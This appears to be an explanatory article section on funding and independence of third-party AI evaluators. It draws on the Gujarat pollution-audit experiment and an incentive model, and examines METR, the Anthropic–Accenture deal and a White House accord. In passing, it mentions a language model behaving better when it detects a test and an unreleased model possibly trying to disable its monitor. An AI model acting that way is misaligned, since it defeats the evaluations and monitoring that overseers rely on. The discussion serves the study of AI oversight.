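Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants in the old system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports mattered most to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its utilities, in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per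 cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the fall in false reports. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water is $7,300.

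### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't settle this question. Random assignment, payment from a pool, the higher fee and the repeated readings all began together at every plant in the new system, so their effects can't be separated.

The fourth change, tying auditors' pay to accuracy, came a year later, and auditors in the new system immediately reported sharply higher pollution. This suggests that the change mattered, but the comparison is over time rather than between randomly chosen groups, so something else might have changed at the same moment. There is also tentative evidence that the repeated readings helped. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at one plant became more accurate at plants under the old system too, presumably because they realised that the engineers might go there as well.

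Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and report as before. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts customers even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

Under the new system, as under the old one, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Plant operators also knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their pollution controls properly that day. Changing who pays the auditor doesn't prevent a plant, a car or a language model from behaving better when it can predict or detect a test.

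### When honesty pays

A simple model shows why one reform may achieve little without the others. Suppose an auditor cares only about money. Let p be the chance that a second team re-checks a false report and exposes it, L the auditor's loss if that happens, and B the business that the auditor gains by pleasing the client. The auditor reports honestly if

p × L > B

Take an evaluator that would lose $5 million of future work if somebody exposed a false report. A favourable report would keep a client worth $2 million. With independent assignment and pay, the client has less to offer, so B falls to $0.3 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

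| Arrangement | p | Expected loss, p × L | B | Which report pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays, few re-checks | 2% | $0.1 million | $2 million | False |
| More re-checks only | 20% | $1 million | $2 million | False |
| Independent assignment and pay only | 2% | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | False |
| Both | 20% | $1 million | $0.3 million | Honest |
| Both, but the client also buys $6 million of consulting | 20% | $1 million | $6.3 million | False |

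Neither reform is enough by itself. In the last row, the evaluator would profit from dishonesty even if it were certain to be exposed, because it would gain $6.3 million and lose only $5 million. An evaluator's other business with the client can therefore matter more than its fee for the evaluation.

For AI, the weak point may be p, because an evaluation of an AI system can be harder to repeat than a pollution test. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model behind most of the July attack before the outside investigators could question it. Two honest evaluators might also read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the monitoring was adequate. If a re-check exposed only a quarter of false reports, p in the fourth row would fall from 20 to 5 per cent and the expected loss to $250,000,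 so a false report would be profitable again.

Sealed transcripts would let the second team confirm that it was reading the same records as the first. Narrow claims, like the four that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI, are easier to re-check than a general opinion about safety.

Auditors' decisions depend on more than profit. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their own results show that better incentives can still change what auditors report. But an auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at a plant, while an embedded evaluator may work beside a developer's staff for months. Personal loyalty could therefore be a bigger problem for the evaluator.

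### Five ways to pay

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Who chooses the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer | The developer |
| Donations | The donors | The developer, from whoever can raise the money |
| Compulsory levy on developers | Lawmakers, or the agency that sets the levy | Whoever the law names, which can still be the developer |
| Pool with random assignment | Whoever runs the pool, and the contributors if it is voluntary | Chance, from an approved list |
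| Government staff | Lawmakers and ministers | The government |

*Direct fees* are quick to arrange and can pay for a lot of work, but they give the developer control over both the witness's budget and its access. *Donations* remove the developer's control over the budget, but the developer still decides whether to grant access, and the donors may have interests of their own.

The United States funds its oversight of financial audits with a *levy*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. The act requires public companies to pay an annual fee based on their market value, so a company that dislikes the board's work can't stop paying for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints the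 board's members and approves its budget.

But the board inspects audit firms and doesn't audit the companies itself. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, although the act moved that task from the managers to a committee of independent directors. Three former SEC chairmen had argued for forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In the model's terms, the act raised p and L but left most of B in place. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

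A similar board for AI could license evaluators and repeat a random share of their work. A levy that no developer could withhold would fund this. The change would be less ambitious than taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. The board would need its own right of access, because otherwise a developer could block the repeat evaluations by keeping the board's team out.

A *pool with random assignment* is closest to what worked in Gujarat, but AI has far fewer organisations to draw from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. They also specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine a training run. The organiser would need a separate list for each speciality, and some lists might contain only two or three names.

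An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would suit AI developers too, but they would give the evaluator and the developer more time to become friends.

*Government staff* don't depend on the developer for their pay. In a second part of the Gujarat experiment, recently retired staff of the regulator were hired to make extra inspections, which raised the number from about two to four per plant each year. In a preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these plants received more citations for violations but didn't significantly reduce their pollution. They think the effect was weak because several steps still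 separated an inspection from any penalty.

The experiment varied the number of inspections and not who carried them out, so it doesn't show that public inspectors are worse than private auditors. The result is a warning that a witness's report may change little unless it obliges somebody to act, and OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert suggests that this applies to AI as well.

### METR's budget and METR's access

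METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. When Anthropic first discussed embedding METR's staff, METR was to use its own money. So if METR publishes a damaging report, Anthropic can't punish it by cancelling a contract.

It could still punish METR in other ways. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The computing that OpenAI donated for the Hugging Face investigation is an example of such free use. An organisation that studies the most advanced AI models can't do much without access to them. In the model, B includes future access, even if no money changes hands.

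Personal ties are harder to remove than fees. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. The criticism has some merit, but it would apply to many qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who previously worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

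An unpaid witness isn't guaranteed control over the published text either. According to Tom's Guide, METR was working under an unpaid agreement when it assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. The October terms for METR's embedded staff are better in this respect, since Anthropic has no veto.

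Developers also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release, although at least 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard for such work. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. None of the five funding sources would change that without a rule on access.

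### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. That is far more than a small non-profit could raise, and it could pay to train many evaluators in a field that has too few.

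Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group that helps large companies use Claude. When it announced the group, Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, which Faculty will evaluate. Accenture could lose consulting work after a report that Claude was unsafe, even if Anthropic never complained. The last row of the table of invented figures shows this situation, though nobody outside the two companies knows the real amounts.

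The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out such business ties, but NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not acknowledge the possible conflict. Choosing Accenture for OpenAI instead would raise the same problem. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic deal.

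Accenture also has more to lose than a small evaluator, because a scandal over a false report could damage all its work advising businesses and governments around the world. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can be a stronger incentive in markets with few auditors, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reports reliably accurate without oversight.

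One reason Anthropic gives for the arrangement is that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice, which will inform its evaluations. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture itself because the work is urgent and no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic's announcement also calls pooled or government funding a better solution. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June. The deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

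The argument from urgency is reasonable for the first year or two, because a levy needs a law and models are improving faster than legislatures usually act. But urgency explains only why Anthropic is paying an evaluator, not why Anthropic picked one that already sells services based on its models. Experience of how businesses use AI is useful for testing safeguards in commercial products, but it seems less relevant to finding out whether an unreleased model has tried to disable its monitor.

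Developers have other reasons to want a say in the choice. They worry about trade secrets, and an evaluator assigned by lot might be working for a competitor. They also know which specialists their models need. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. His concern also applies to a central pool, whose organiser would have a lot of power over which evaluators got work.

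Letting developers object to an evaluator for specific reasons, such as a contract with a competitor, could address most of these concerns. Developers could reject a listed evaluator but wouldn't choose the replacement.

### What the accord and the laws leave to developers

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary White House accord, which has four layers of control: a promised outside auditor, safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

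Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, which puts the arrangement in the first row of the funding comparison. The companies also plan to meet to agree on standards, so they will help write the rules for their own examination.

The auditor's task is narrow too. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A monitor that covers only half of a company's agents could pass that test if the company intended to cover only half. The auditor might never have to consider whether the plan was good enough.

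The board committee is the most promising part of the accord. It resembles the committee of independent directors that hires a public company's financial auditor. The AI committee would oversee the auditors and receive their reports, but the accord doesn't expressly give it the power to hire or dismiss them. A company could add that power voluntarily, which would make it harder for managers to replace an auditor whose findings they disliked. The accord also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

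Kokotajlo thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, though the developers still appoint the evaluators. The code allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find anyone qualified.

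Two California bills from 2025 proposed regulating the evaluators. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Fathom has campaigned for this kind of system, in which state-approved verifiers check developers.

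State approval can keep out incompetent or obviously conflicted verifiers. But Gujarat licensed its auditors and could punish them for lying, and about 29 per cent of their readings still falsely showed compliance. If developers can choose among several approved verifiers, they have the same reason as the Gujarat factories to prefer a lenient one. To prevent this, the state would have to assign verifiers to developers or re-check a share of the verifiers' work itself.
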